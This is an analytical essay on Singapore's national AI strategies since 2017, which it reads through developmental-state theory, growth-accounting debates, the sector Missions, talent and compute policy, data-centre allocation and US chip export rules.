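# Singapore's National AI Strategy and the developmental city-state

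## What is a developmental state, and how did Singapore become one?

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people on an island at the tip of the Malay Peninsula. It industrialised from the 1960s under a government that picked industries, courted foreign firms to build them and owned many large companies. The government now applies much of that method to artificial intelligence. It published a National AI Strategy in 2019, a second one in December 2023 and an update in May 2026. This AI includes large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce language. Training and running AI models requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, but Singapore buys its advanced chips abroad and has little land or energy to spare. On safety, the government relies on voluntary testing and guidance and has passed no general AI law.

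Political scientists call a government a developmental state if it makes economic growth its first aim and steers investment towards chosen industries through a capable bureaucracy. They have argued for forty years about whether such governments cause growth or are merely in power while it happens, and Singapore is one of the harder cases to judge.

### The idea and its tests

The theory of the developmental state began with Japan. *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson, 1982) follows Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975, focusing on the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Johnson contrasted Japan, where officials decided which industries the country ought to have, with the United States, where officials police how firms compete and mostly leave open which industries the country ends up with. He thought the difference lay in the purpose of intervention rather than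 the amount, since every state intervenes.

Late in the book, Johnson turned Japan into a model for others, in passages that Yang reproduces in his notes. A small, elite bureaucracy chooses which industries to build up and how, and supervises competition among the firms. Much of its power is informal, with officials advising companies case by case instead of waiting for a law to cover the situation. In Johnson's account, the model requires that "the politicians reign and the bureaucrats rule," with the legislature and the courts keeping to "safety valve" functions.

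Why don't officials with so much discretion enrich themselves, or their friends in business? The sociologist Peter Evans studied this question by comparing the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), he argued that successful states need both independence from business and close ties to it. Merit recruitment and long careers make officials loyal to the service, so they can act against the wishes of any one firm. Dense ties to business give them the information they need to steer an industry, and partners to carry out the plans.

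Together the two books yield a list that a reader can hold up against any country:

- The government puts growth ahead of its other domestic aims and stakes its right to rule on delivering it.
- A small civil service recruits the best graduates on merit and keeps them.
- One agency leads on industry, as MITI did.
- Politicians shield that agency from the legislature, the courts and interest groups.
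- Officials work through markets, using credit, tax breaks and advice, and leave most production to private firms that have to compete.
- Officials stay in constant touch with business and can still refuse it.

Carroll and Jarvis, in *Disembedding Autonomy*, place Singapore with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the economies that scholars have explained this way. Singapore fits the first four points about as well as any country does, but the last two need amending. Japanese officials nurtured private Japanese manufacturers, and Korean officials directed credit to the chaebol, family-run conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai. Taiwan kept large state firms in basic industries, while private local companies did most of the exporting. Singapore in 1960 had merchants and bankers but few industrialists, and its home market was too small to shelter any while they learned. Its government brought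 in foreign manufacturers and founded state companies where nobody else would invest.

Evans calls a state a "midwife" when it helps private entrepreneurs into a new industry, and a "demiurge" when it founds its own companies to make ordinary goods for sale. He expected midwives to do better, but Singapore prospered while acting as a demiurge on a large scale. Another of his findings fits Singapore rather well. Once local computer firms in the three countries he studied had allied themselves with multinationals, they depended more on their partners' technology than on state protection, and officials lost leverage over them. Singapore started from roughly that position. Its officials could offer an American chip maker low taxes and a ready site, but they had little means of making it share its technology or stay.

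### From Winsemius to Biopolis

The People's Action Party (PAP) took office in 1959, when Singapore was a self-governing British colony with high unemployment and an economy that depended on its port. In 1960 the United Nations sent a mission led by the Dutch economist Albert Winsemius to work out how Singapore might industrialise. The mission proposed labour-intensive manufacturing, foreign know-how and a single board to run the programme. Winsemius also advised the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, to leave the statue of Stamford Raffles, the colony's British founder, in place as a signal to Western investors. He remained an adviser until 1984.

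The Economic Development Board (EDB) opened on 1 August 1961. It is a statutory board, a public agency under a ministry but with its own founding law, management and budget. It was to have a capital of S$100 million, compared with its predecessor's S$1 million. In its first years, the EDB lent money at moderate rates, planned a S$23 million shipyard with the Japanese firm Ishikawajima-Harima, and began turning some 9,000 acres at Jurong, in the west of the island, into an industrial estate. A firm that wanted land had three months to submit a building plan and two years to build, and received its lease only after it had built.

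The early plans assumed a common market with Malaya, but that prospect ended when Singapore left Malaysia in 1965, two years after joining. Officials turned to exports and therefore to multinationals, which already had customers. A 1967 law cut the tax on approved export profits from 40 to 4 per cent. A year later the government moved the industrial estates and the lending to separate bodies so that the EDB could concentrate on attracting investors. EDB officers abroad found companies, and their colleagues at home arranged the site, power, permits and workers, so that an investor dealt with one office. In the 1970s the EDB also ran training centres jointly with firms such as Philips, Tata and the German camera maker Rollei. Rollei shut its Singapore plants in 1981, but other employers could hire the precision workers it had trained.

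State ownership also grew. By the early 1970s the finance ministry held shares in dozens of companies. Some filled gaps left by private investors, and others took over facilities from the departing British forces, such as the naval dockyard at Sembawang. In 1974 the government founded Temasek, an investment company, so that officials who wrote the rules for banking or shipping would no longer act as shareholders too. It transferred 35 of its holdings to Temasek, worth about S$354 million at the time, including an airline, a steel mill and a bird park. Singaporeans call such firms government-linked companies. The state holds a large or controlling share, usually through Temasek, and managers run them commercially. Outsiders have long wondered how separate the companies are from the government, since former officials and military officers often run them.

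Labour was in a weak bargaining position. In the early 1960s the government broke the left-wing unions, partly by arresting their leaders, and the surviving federation, the National Trades Union Congress, worked closely with the PAP. Laws passed in 1968 removed hiring, dismissal and promotion from collective bargaining, and strikes all but disappeared. From 1972 a National Wages Council of government, unions and employers issued yearly pay guidelines, and for most of the decade it kept raises modest to keep exports cheap. In 1979 it instead recommended three years of steep increases to push low-wage factories to upgrade or leave. A levy on employers of low-paid workers funded training. By most accounts the wage increases went too far, and in response to the 1985 recession the government cut employers' compulsory savings contributions from 25 to 10 per cent of wages. Deliberately raising labour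 costs and then cutting them sharply within a few years required unusual control over the economy.

Two later drives, in computing and biomedicine, look most like the AI strategies. The government set up a National Computer Board in 1981 and started by computerising the civil service, training programmers as it went. This made the state the first big customer for the skills it wanted the country to have. In 1989 it added TradeNet, which let traders file customs documents electronically. The biomedical drive of 2000 was riskier because this time officials wanted original research. They paid for laboratories, recruited senior scientists from overseas and opened a research campus, Biopolis, in 2003. Foreign drug companies built plants fairly quickly, but large home-grown ones have been much slower to appear.

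### What the growth was made of

Between 1966 and 1990 Singapore's output grew by 8.5 per cent a year. To see where growth like that comes from, economists split it up:

*output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + productivity growth*

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Productivity growth is what remains after accounting for the other terms, so it includes improvements in technology and organisation as well as any errors in measuring those terms.

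Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, found that capital had grown by 11.5 per cent a year and labour by 5.7 per cent, counting a better-educated worker as more labour. Labour's share of income was 0.47, which leaves 0.53 for capital:

*8.5 = (0.53 × 11.5) + (0.47 × 5.7) + productivity = 6.1 + 2.7 − 0.3*

Productivity therefore reduced growth slightly. The journal version, Young (1995), revised the figure to plus 0.2, which is still close to zero. Singapore had grown by using more capital and labour. Investment rose from 11 per cent of output in 1960 to 47 per cent in 1984. The share of the population at work rose from 27 to 51 per cent, and the share of workers with at least some secondary schooling rose from 16 to 66 per cent. No country can repeat increases of that size. Young estimated that productivity in Hong Kong, whose government steered the economy far less, grew by 2.3 per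 cent a year over much the same period. He reports that Singapore's government gave him unpublished data even though it disputed all his conclusions.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, came at the same quantity from prices. If an economy gets more out of each unit of capital and labour, somebody must be earning more per unit:

*productivity growth = capital share × growth in the return to capital + labour share × growth in real wages*

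With consistent data, the two formulas must give the same result. In Young's figures, capital grows 3 points a year faster than output, so if its share of income holds steady, the return on each unit of capital must fall by 3 per cent a year, enough to halve it over the period. Wages per unit of labour rise by 2.8 per cent. Putting these rates into the second formula gives −0.3 again. But Hsieh found that actual returns to capital in Singapore were roughly constant. Replacing the −3 with zero, and changing nothing else, raises productivity growth to about 1.3 per cent a year. Hsieh's own estimates, which use different data and cover roughly 1970 to 1990, average 1.8.

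The dispute therefore depends on whether the return to capital fell. Fernald and Neiman (2011), in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, argue that the answer differed between firms. Favoured firms, many of them foreign, had tax breaks and cheap finance that other firms lacked. On their account, Hsieh's measures covered only the unfavoured firms and missed the growing subsidies to the others, while shrinking monopoly profits made Young's implied return fall faster than the true cost of capital. Once they allow for both, technology growth for the whole economy is slightly negative, close to Young's estimate. The difference between the two groups is more informative than this total. Favoured firms grew by nearly 10 per cent a year while their technology declined, and unfavoured firms grew by about 6 per cent while theirs improved.

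This is the most direct evidence on the EDB's method. On these estimates, the incentives brought in factories and output but did not raise the level of technology. The estimates need some caution because Fernald and Neiman had to piece the two sectors together from incomplete data. Young also complained that the official index left at least 40 per cent of manufacturing output uncorrected for price changes, and electronics prices were falling. Still, anyone defending the high estimate now has to explain why the subsidies do not undermine it.

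The growth was still real: output per head rose by 6.6 per cent a year, and many governments have invested heavily in industry without achieving anything similar. But much of Singapore's growth depended on its people putting off consumption. Later studies still give reason for concern. *Singapore's Productivity Puzzle*, a paper on the trade ministry's website, applied Hsieh's method to 1997–2009 and again found faster productivity growth than the usual method gives, but the gains came through returns to capital, while wages were sluggish. Bhaskaran and Chiang (2020) argue in *Singapore's poor productivity performance* that Singapore still trails its peers, partly because easy access to migrant labour has weakened firms' reasons to invest.

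### One party in charge

The PAP has governed continuously since 1959. It held every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1981, and won 87 of 97 at the 2025 election. In *The Political Economy of Singapore's Industrialization* (1989), the political scientist Garry Rodan argued that the economic strategy rested on this dominance. The party had defeated the labour left and owed little to local business, so it could hand manufacturing to foreign firms and hold down wages without either group rebelling. In later work he stressed that outside checks remained weak: the press was tame, the government consulted on its own terms, and its openness about economic data did not extend to political accountability. On this reading, Johnson's "safety valve" barely exists, and a bad policy can continue for a long time before anyone with power objects.

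Defenders reply that the same conditions let ministers plan decades ahead. They point to low corruption, well-paid officials and a habit of dropping policies that fail, as with the wage increases. Free-market admirers credit somewhat different virtues, which Cheang, Barua and colleagues (2024) list in the title of an essay collection for Canada's Fraser Institute, *Meritocracy, Personal Responsibility, and Encouraging Investment*. I think the better argument would be that a multinational that finds Singapore badly run can build its next plant in Penang, and that officials know this because they depend on foreign investment. That is a check on the government, but it protects investors and does little for a Singaporean with a complaint about wages or housing.

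Growth rates cannot show whether one-party rule helped Singapore develop. Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan grew at broadly similar rates per head, but British officials ran Hong Kong and the other two were under authoritarian rule for most of the period, so none provides a democratic comparison. Zaire under Mobutu also had one-party rule, and Evans uses it as his example of a predatory state, one that takes from society and gives nothing useful back. Any benefit from one-party rule in Singapore depended on the civil service and exposure to world markets.

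### Working behind someone else's frontier

Singapore has almost always worked with technology that other countries invented, which makes its experience directly relevant to AI. Ho and Hoon (2006), in *Growth Accounting for a Follower-Economy in a World of Ideas*, account for this and reach a more favourable conclusion than Young. They attribute about 52 per cent of the growth in output per worker between 1970 and 2002 to Singapore's getting better at using ideas from five leading economies. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a good share of what Young counts as accumulation, especially schooling, may have been needed to absorb those ideas.

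If that is right, the tools most likely to carry over are those that help people use a technology: training, a civil service that buys early, and an agency that can bring a foreign laboratory, a local bank and a university into one project. The EDB already does this kind of work with AI firms, and Temasek invests in them. Choosing industries is harder to carry over. MITI's officials could look to the American steel and car industries to see roughly where Japan was heading, but there is no mature AI industry for Singapore to study. Singapore has never had much leverage over foreign firms, and it has even less in AI, where a handful of companies own the leading models. The old offer of a serviced site in exchange for jobs also works badly for data centres, which employ few people and use a lot of power.

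## What do Singapore's AI strategies aim at, and have they delivered?

Singapore's planners have chosen uses for AI, which has spared them much of the difficulty of choosing an AI industry. Since 2017 they have looked for ways hospitals, ports and banks could use the technology, and have left the largest models to companies abroad. That aim has hardly changed in nine years, but the government has revised its approach three times.

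### From projects to Missions

The National Research Foundation, which funds much of Singapore's public research, announced AI Singapore in May 2017 with up to S$150 million over five years. *AI.SG* (2017), the launch announcement now on the website of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), lists the EDB as one of the partners. In it, officials promised 100 projects with companies and other users, starting in finance, healthcare and city management. They wanted the country's research groups to work together and companies to use the results.

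In November 2019 the government built its first National AI Strategy around five large projects in freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised teaching and border clearance. It also opened a National AI Office to coordinate the work, according to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019). The projects were meant to guide research spending, create early demand that kept skilled people and firms in Singapore, and show what digital infrastructure the country needed, according to Smart Nation's official summary, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In four of the five, the main customer was the state itself, much as it had been when the National Computer Board computerised the civil service in the 1980s. The government's update of May 2026 gives many examples of AI in use but no results for these five projects.

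The second strategy, NAIS 2.0, followed in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. In *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, the government explains why it replaced the first one. A few companies and countries held most of the scarce talent and resources, other small countries were bidding for them, and a handful of flagship projects could not spread AI through the whole economy. So the Singapore government's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) turned to general conditions, which it calls "enablers". There are ten, in three "systems":

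- Activity drivers: industry, government and research.
- People and communities: talent, capabilities and placemaking, meaning a physical home for the AI community.
- Infrastructure and environment: compute, data, a trusted environment and international leadership.

Smart Nation's *Harnessing AI for the public good* sets out the strategy's 15 actions on a single page. The list is so broad that it is hard to fail at, and the only action with a number is the one for a pool of 15,000 AI practitioners.

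In the February 2026 budget, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, who had launched NAIS 2.0 as deputy prime minister, set up a National AI Council, which he chairs. He also announced national AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, finance, healthcare and connectivity (air, sea and land transport). These sectors produced about 40 per cent of Singapore's output in 2025. The update of 20 May 2026 kept the ten enablers, renaming placemaking "ecosystem integration", and tied them to the Missions. Tech Edition's *Singapore updates national AI strategy with sector missions and stronger governance* reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, called the update a "double-click" rather than a reboot. In the update, the government says that most firms using AI are still experimenting and that few have earned much from it. It also warns of a "K-shaped" outcome, in which a few firms and workers pull away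 from the rest.

Under the 2019 strategy, officials picked an application and had it built. Under NAIS 2.0, they supplied training, data and computing power, and relied on firms to find uses for them. With a Mission, they name a problem that a whole sector shares. They then try to attract the best AI companies to Singapore to solve it by offering data, customers and a place to test. The EDB once attracted factories to Jurong in a similar way, by offering serviced land.

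A separate review of the whole economy reached much the same position. The government set up the Economic Strategy Review in August 2025, and its committees held more than 80 consultation sessions (Tan, 2026, *Economic review wraps up with call for Singapore to adapt faster*). Their final report, in June 2026, advised Singapore to become a hub for developing and deploying AI solutions and not to compete over the largest models or data centres (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore targets global leadership in AI solutions*). The committees reasoned that Singapore lacks the scale of larger economies (quoted in BritCham, *S’pore should be enabler of AI solutions at scale*). That is hard to dispute, since leading labs spend more in a year than Singapore has budgeted for public AI research over five years. But a country that specialises in deployment has to accept the model owners' prices and terms, and the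 export rules of the countries where those owners are based.

### What a Mission looks like

Finance is the most developed example. On 18 November, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong announced three Missions for the sector in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (Gan, 2026). He also chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator.

One Mission concerns financial crime. A scammer can move a victim's money through several banks within minutes, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain, which may look ordinary. Five banks are now pooling transaction data securely so that AI models can search for patterns across all five. In early 2027, MAS will begin studying how a permanent system should work and who should govern it, according to Chiang (2026) in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*.

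Another deals with loans to small businesses, which often cannot give a bank enough information to judge them. MAS will invite AI companies to build lending tools and test them on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Officials will decide what permanent data systems to build only after seeing whether the tools help.

The remaining Mission is about AI agents, programs that can make payments on a user's behalf. Somebody has to establish whose agent it is, how much it may spend and who answers for a mistake. Gan holds that the bank or business stays accountable. The Future of Finance Institute, which MAS announced in June, will run an "Agentic Money Sandbox" where financial institutions can test such payments within set limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026).

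The case for state involvement is strongest for the scam project. Banks compete and owe their customers secrecy, so they are unlikely to pool records unless a regulator brings them together, and MAS regulates all of them. The case is weaker for lending, where a bank can already profit by judging small firms better than its rivals do. All three Missions were at the trial or design stage in November 2026. Gan announced them days after new American licensing rules for advanced chips. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance* (Low, 2026) points out that these rules made the supply of computing power less certain.

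### Training people and importing them

*Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy* (Wong, 2023) divided the people Singapore needed into creators, who do original work; practitioners, who build and run AI systems; and users. Wong wanted only a small number of creators and expected to recruit many of them abroad. By May 2026, nine foreign researchers held AI visiting professorships. One, Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich, works with Singapore hospitals and laboratories on predicting hip fractures from 3D simulations. Some Singaporeans have also come home or stayed, including Yi Tay, who leads a Google DeepMind team in Singapore that works on Gemini, the company's main model. A few people like that could matter more to a city of six million than any of the training targets.

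Singapore trains more of its practitioners at home. In the AI Apprenticeship Programme, AI Singapore pays trainees while they study and then has them build a system for a real organisation. At least 20 batches have graduated. NAIS 2.0 promised to redesign the programme to take many more people, and a newer version trains apprentices alongside companies' AI teams.

Wong said that 15,000 practitioners would be more than triple the existing number, so there must have been fewer than 5,000 in 2023. In the 2026 update, the Singapore government reports "good momentum" towards the target, which it now describes as a five-year target. It lists the training schemes but doesn't say how many practitioners there are now, though it gives many other figures, including the 31,000 bots that civil servants have built. Without that number, nobody outside the government can tell whether the programme is on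 schedule at the halfway point.

The target may also have become less important. The government now considers the biggest change since 2023 to be the growing value of people who are not AI specialists. It plans to make 100,000 workers "AI bilingual" in three years, starting with accountants and lawyers, meaning they know their own field well and know enough about AI to change how they work in it. Another 40,000 workers, all in technology, are to learn to direct AI agents as well as write code. Anyone who takes an approved course gets six months' free use of premium AI tools. The National Trades Union Congress has set up more than 3,800 committees in which employers and workers plan training together, and it is now shifting their focus to AI. The committees are part of the long-standing partnership between government, unions and employers, and the state can use them to reach thousands of workplaces.

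### Foreign labs and local firms

NAIS 2.0 asked companies to set up AI centres of excellence in Singapore, teams that would build products as well as use them. More than 70 have done so, but their centres do very different work. Sea, a Singapore internet company, trains its own models for its shopping service. The insurer Manulife opened a centre to improve customer service, and Oracle's centre lets companies train staff on its cloud. The official total does not separate teams that invent technology from teams that install it, and it comes without figures for jobs or sales.

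The EDB courts foreign AI companies much as it once courted electronics makers. Microsoft Research Asia and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories, and younger American AI companies such as Sierra and Cognition have offices. Microsoft's researchers also supervise doctoral students from two local universities under an industrial postgraduate programme, and the EDB helps to fund such placements. Like the workers Rollei trained in the 1970s, people trained in these laboratories will keep their skills if the laboratories close. The EDB also supports, with other agencies, MARVEL-AI, a S$150 million programme to discover and test new industrial materials with AI and automation. Like the biomedical drive of 2000, it is a bet on original research in a field where larger countries already compete.

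Enterprise Singapore, the statutory board for local companies, launched Champions of AI in October 2026. The programme will help 24 large firms plan and carry out company-wide changes, according to *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI* (Subhani, 2026). Small firms get shared tools and workshops where owners build a working prototype for their own business. More than 280 took part in a pilot. The broader National AI Impact Programme is meant to reach 10,000 firms in three years. Singapore has some 300,000 small and medium-sized firms, so even meeting that target would directly reach only about 3 per cent of them.

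The strategies may have delivered most within the government itself. More than 73,000 public officers, roughly half the total, use its AI assistant, Pair, every month. The company registrar says its CLAIR tool lets it check more than twice as many financial statements as before for possible disclosure problems. The land transport agency has cut the time to report on a system's security weaknesses from two weeks to a day. These are the agencies' own figures, but unlike a count of centres, they describe finished work.

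### Research and two language models

The government has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030, twice what it set aside in its research plan to 2020. Part of the money will pay for new research centres in public institutes to work on responsible AI, AI that needs less computing power, and agents and robots. A separate programme funds 19 teams in five countries to use AI in other sciences, on problems such as vaccine development and early cancer detection.

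The best-known products so far are two families of language models, which the government has released openly with their training data. AI Singapore makes SEA-LION, for the languages of Southeast Asia, and the research agency A*STAR makes MERaLiON, which handles speech, including local accents and dialects. American and Chinese models, trained mostly on more widely spoken languages, had served the region poorly. The government counts more than 60 deployments of SEA-LION. The Indonesian company GoTo built its own model on SEA-LION and uses that model in its ride-hailing app to understand Indonesian.

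AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, but later versions start from open models by Google, Meta and Alibaba and add regional data. This fits the Review's advice and costs far less. It also leaves the project at risk of being overtaken, because each new generation of foreign models tends to handle Southeast Asian languages better than the last. The regional datasets were meant to fill gaps in foreign models, and they may stay useful longer than the SEA-LION models because anyone can use them, including foreign developers.

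### Where Temasek fits

Temasek has far more money to invest in AI than any of these programmes. It has invested in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and in 2025 it joined an infrastructure fund led by BlackRock, Microsoft and others that buys and builds data centres. In April 2026 it split into three parts: one for global investments, one for its large Singapore companies, and one for funds and partnerships. Temasek says the government takes no part in its investment decisions.

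Its foreign AI holdings are consistent with that. A small stake in an American developer may pay well, but it does not oblige the developer to hire in Singapore or reserve computing power for the country. Returns and strategy are harder to separate at home. Subhani names ten of the 24 Champions, and eight of them are Temasek companies, including the bank DBS, the port operator PSA, Singapore Airlines and the telecoms group Singtel. In October, Singtel's technology subsidiary NCS opened an "AI Mission Centre" and announced projects at Changi Airport and the Institute of Mental Health, according to CNA's *NCS opens AI Mission Centre in Ang Mo Kio* (2026). The airport and the hospital are also state-owned.

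Enterprise Singapore can approach the companies without ministers having to direct Temasek, and the companies' managers have commercial reasons to accept free advice. The arrangement quickly gives new tools a large first customer, but it could leave less room for start-ups if state-linked suppliers win most of the work from state-linked buyers. The 165 start-ups that have gone through government-backed accelerators need customers too, and the update says only that some of them have revenue.

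### What the results can show

The main evidence on adoption comes from official surveys. The share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2 per cent in 2023 to 14.5 per cent in 2024, while the share of larger firms rose from 44.0 to 62.5 per cent. The government stresses the tripling among smaller firms, but the gap between the two groups widened from about 40 percentage points to 48, which is the K-shaped outcome that officials say they fear. The government was still relying on these 2024 figures in May 2026, although AI tools had changed a great deal by then. It also reports that three quarters of the workforce use AI, though many of them are presumably using chatbots that their employers never adopted.

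Singapore's high international rankings are weak evidence that its AI strategies have worked. In the update, the government cites third place in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which combines measures of investment, innovation and implementation, and second place in a Microsoft report that estimates how many people use AI tools. Singapore would probably rank high on both even without an AI strategy, because it is rich, well connected and full of multinational companies, and its working language is English. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI and is investing heavily in Singapore.

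None of these numbers separates the effect of policy from everything else that happened after ChatGPT appeared. Firms that apply for help are probably more interested in AI than firms that do not, so comparing the two would overstate the programmes' effect. A fairer test would compare firms that received support with similar applicants still waiting for it. Enterprise Singapore plans to expand its small-business workshops in 2027 and could run that test by admitting applicants in random order. One reason to run it is that firms favoured by the EDB's past incentives grew quickly while their technology got worse, according to Fernald and Neiman.

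In August 2026 Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee made a related complaint in *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (The Straits Times, 2026). They wrote that Singapore had plenty of strategies and grants, but that pilot projects show effort, not whether AI is creating economic value. They had just visited Beijing, where the AI already running in factories, transport and healthcare impressed them more than the models did.

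The government had conceded much of this in May, when it acknowledged that most firms were still experimenting. Its answer is to push promising trials into wider use through the Missions and the Champions programme. Yu (2026), in *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment*, also sees a move away from "pilot-heavy experimentation". But the new programmes' targets still mostly count the firms and workers reached, and a company can complete a workshop without increasing its sales or lowering its production costs. The Mission on financial crime will be easier to judge because the police publish scam figures twice a year. Victims in Singapore lost more than S$1.1 billion to scams in 2024.

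## How does a city-state secure computing power?

The AI tools planned under the Missions will depend on chips and fuel from abroad. Singapore generates about 95 per cent of its electricity from imported natural gas. It has little open land for solar panels, and the government has promised net-zero emissions by 2050. The country uses between 6 and 7 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a one-gigawatt campus of the kind American AI companies now build would use about a seventh of that. Singapore's factories make roughly a tenth of the world's semiconductors, but these are mostly memory and chips made with older processes. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

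### Choosing who may build

In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for new data centres. It lifted the pause in 2022 and began holding competitions in which operators bid for a share of a fixed number of megawatts. The EDB and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the statutory board for the digital sector, jointly choose the winners. In July 2023 they awarded about 80 megawatts in the pilot round to Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

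Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia each won 50 megawatts in the second round, which ended on 21 August 2026, according to *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026). The agencies judged bidders on their energy plans and on what they would bring to Singapore, such as advanced AI computing and joint research with local partners. More than 20 companies had applied. The EDB once had to court investors, but it now turns away most data-centre applicants and can set demanding terms for the rest.

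The energy terms may be the hardest to meet. At least half the new capacity must run on green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, or solar panels built into walls. Singapore would have to import most of this too, apart from the solar power, and the world still produces little low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia. The awards are also provisional, and building is slow. Equinix expects to open the data centre it won in 2023 at the end of 2026, and at that pace the latest four would open around 2029. The agencies will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026), so the next round would come in 2028 at the earliest. A separate scheme remains open to companies with an unusually strong case.

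The two competitions have therefore released about 280 megawatts since the pause began. Singapore already had more than 1,400 megawatts of data centres in 2024, when IMDA promised at least 300 megawatts more in the near term in its Green Data Centre Roadmap. The August awards cover two thirds of that. IMDA also wants every data centre, within ten years, to use no more than 1.3 units of electricity in total for each unit that reaches the computers. Most of the extra electricity goes to cooling, which takes more power in a hot, humid climate.

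So far the government has had most leverage over operators who want new capacity. The planned Digital Infrastructure Act would raise the minimum environmental standards for data centres generally. Ministers first proposed the law in response to a cooling failure at an Equinix data centre in October 2023, which cut off customers of two banks, DBS and Citibank. Major data centres and cloud providers could be fined up to S$1 million under the proposed Bill, according to The Straits Times.

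### Public machines and rented ones

Singapore's researchers, companies and public agencies can get computing power from a public supercomputer or rent it from foreign cloud companies. The state helps some local firms pay for the cloud services.

The National Supercomputing Centre owns Singapore's public supercomputers. Its ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 H100 chips, which Nvidia announced in 2022. ASPIRE 2A+ and the older ASPIRE 2A have supported the MERaLiON speech models, a hospital tool that codes medical documents, and detailed climate modelling. By comparison, the American company xAI reported in January 2026 that its two Colossus sites in the Memphis area had the computing power of more than one million H100s, over 3,000 times that of ASPIRE 2A+.

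A rough calculation shows what 320 chips can do. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of the maximum. Over three months, or 7.8 million seconds:

*320 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 10²⁴ operations*

Meta used slightly less computing than this to train the largest of its Llama 2 models, released in 2023. ASPIRE 2A+ could therefore train a respectable model by 2023 standards if it did nothing else for three months. Adapting an already trained model, as AI Singapore now does for SEA-LION, takes far less computing.

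Cost, not electricity, is the main limit on the size of the public machine. Its 320 chips and their servers draw less than half a megawatt. The 200 megawatts awarded in August could run about 150,000 H100s if operators used all of it for AI, which they will not. A larger public machine would also soon be out of date. The Singapore government began a modest expansion in 2026 with a successor, ASPIRE 2B. It plans to combine its own machines with cloud services and partner centres abroad, so that researchers can get more computing power when they need it.

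Foreign cloud companies invest far more. Amazon Web Services (AWS) plans to have invested S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, including about S$11.5 billion it had already spent by 2023. Microsoft plans to have invested S$7.0 billion by 2029. Neither sum measures how much computing power Singapore will gain, because both also cover ordinary cloud services, and the AWS figure includes running costs. The companies will sell much of the capacity to customers elsewhere in the region, and they decide which chips to install and what to charge.

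The Enterprise Compute Initiative, a S$150 million programme from the 2025 budget, offers local firms cloud credits, AI tools and advice on turning a prototype into something staff use. More than 350 companies had joined by May 2026. The partners are Google, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, so the subsidy makes foreign computing power cheaper without adding any that Singapore controls. This makes sense for a small firm that needs a few chips for a few weeks, but it also extends a reliance on foreign multinationals that began in the 1960s.

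### What Nvidia sells "to Singapore"

Singapore keeps far fewer AI chips than Nvidia's accounts suggest. The company attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips stay there, according to Tham (2026) in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

Nvidia reported that sales billed to Singapore made up 22 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the quarter to October 2024 and again in the quarter to July 2025. The 1 per cent figure appears to come from Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, who told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. This is also a share of worldwide revenue, not of the sales billed to Singapore.

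The two figures differ because a multinational often handles purchasing for many countries through one office. An American cloud company can have its Singapore subsidiary pay for servers that travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Texas. Nvidia then records a sale to Singapore, even though the chips never enter the country. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia had revenue of US$130.5 billion and billed 18 per cent of it, or US$23.7 billion, to Singapore. By the minister's figure, less than US$1.3 billion of goods arrived there, so at least 94 per cent of what Nvidia billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

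Some of the chips billed to Singapore may have gone to China, where American law bars the export of the most advanced ones. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that American customers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the data-centre chip revenue billed to Singapore that quarter. That makes Singapore's 22 per cent share of Nvidia's billed revenue look much less suspicious. But her figure describes the customers at the time of sale, and smugglers can move chips afterwards. Chinese companies can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet.

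### The American licence rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, addressed both possibilities in a rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It announced the rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau's stated reason is that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may end up with users whom American law bars. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

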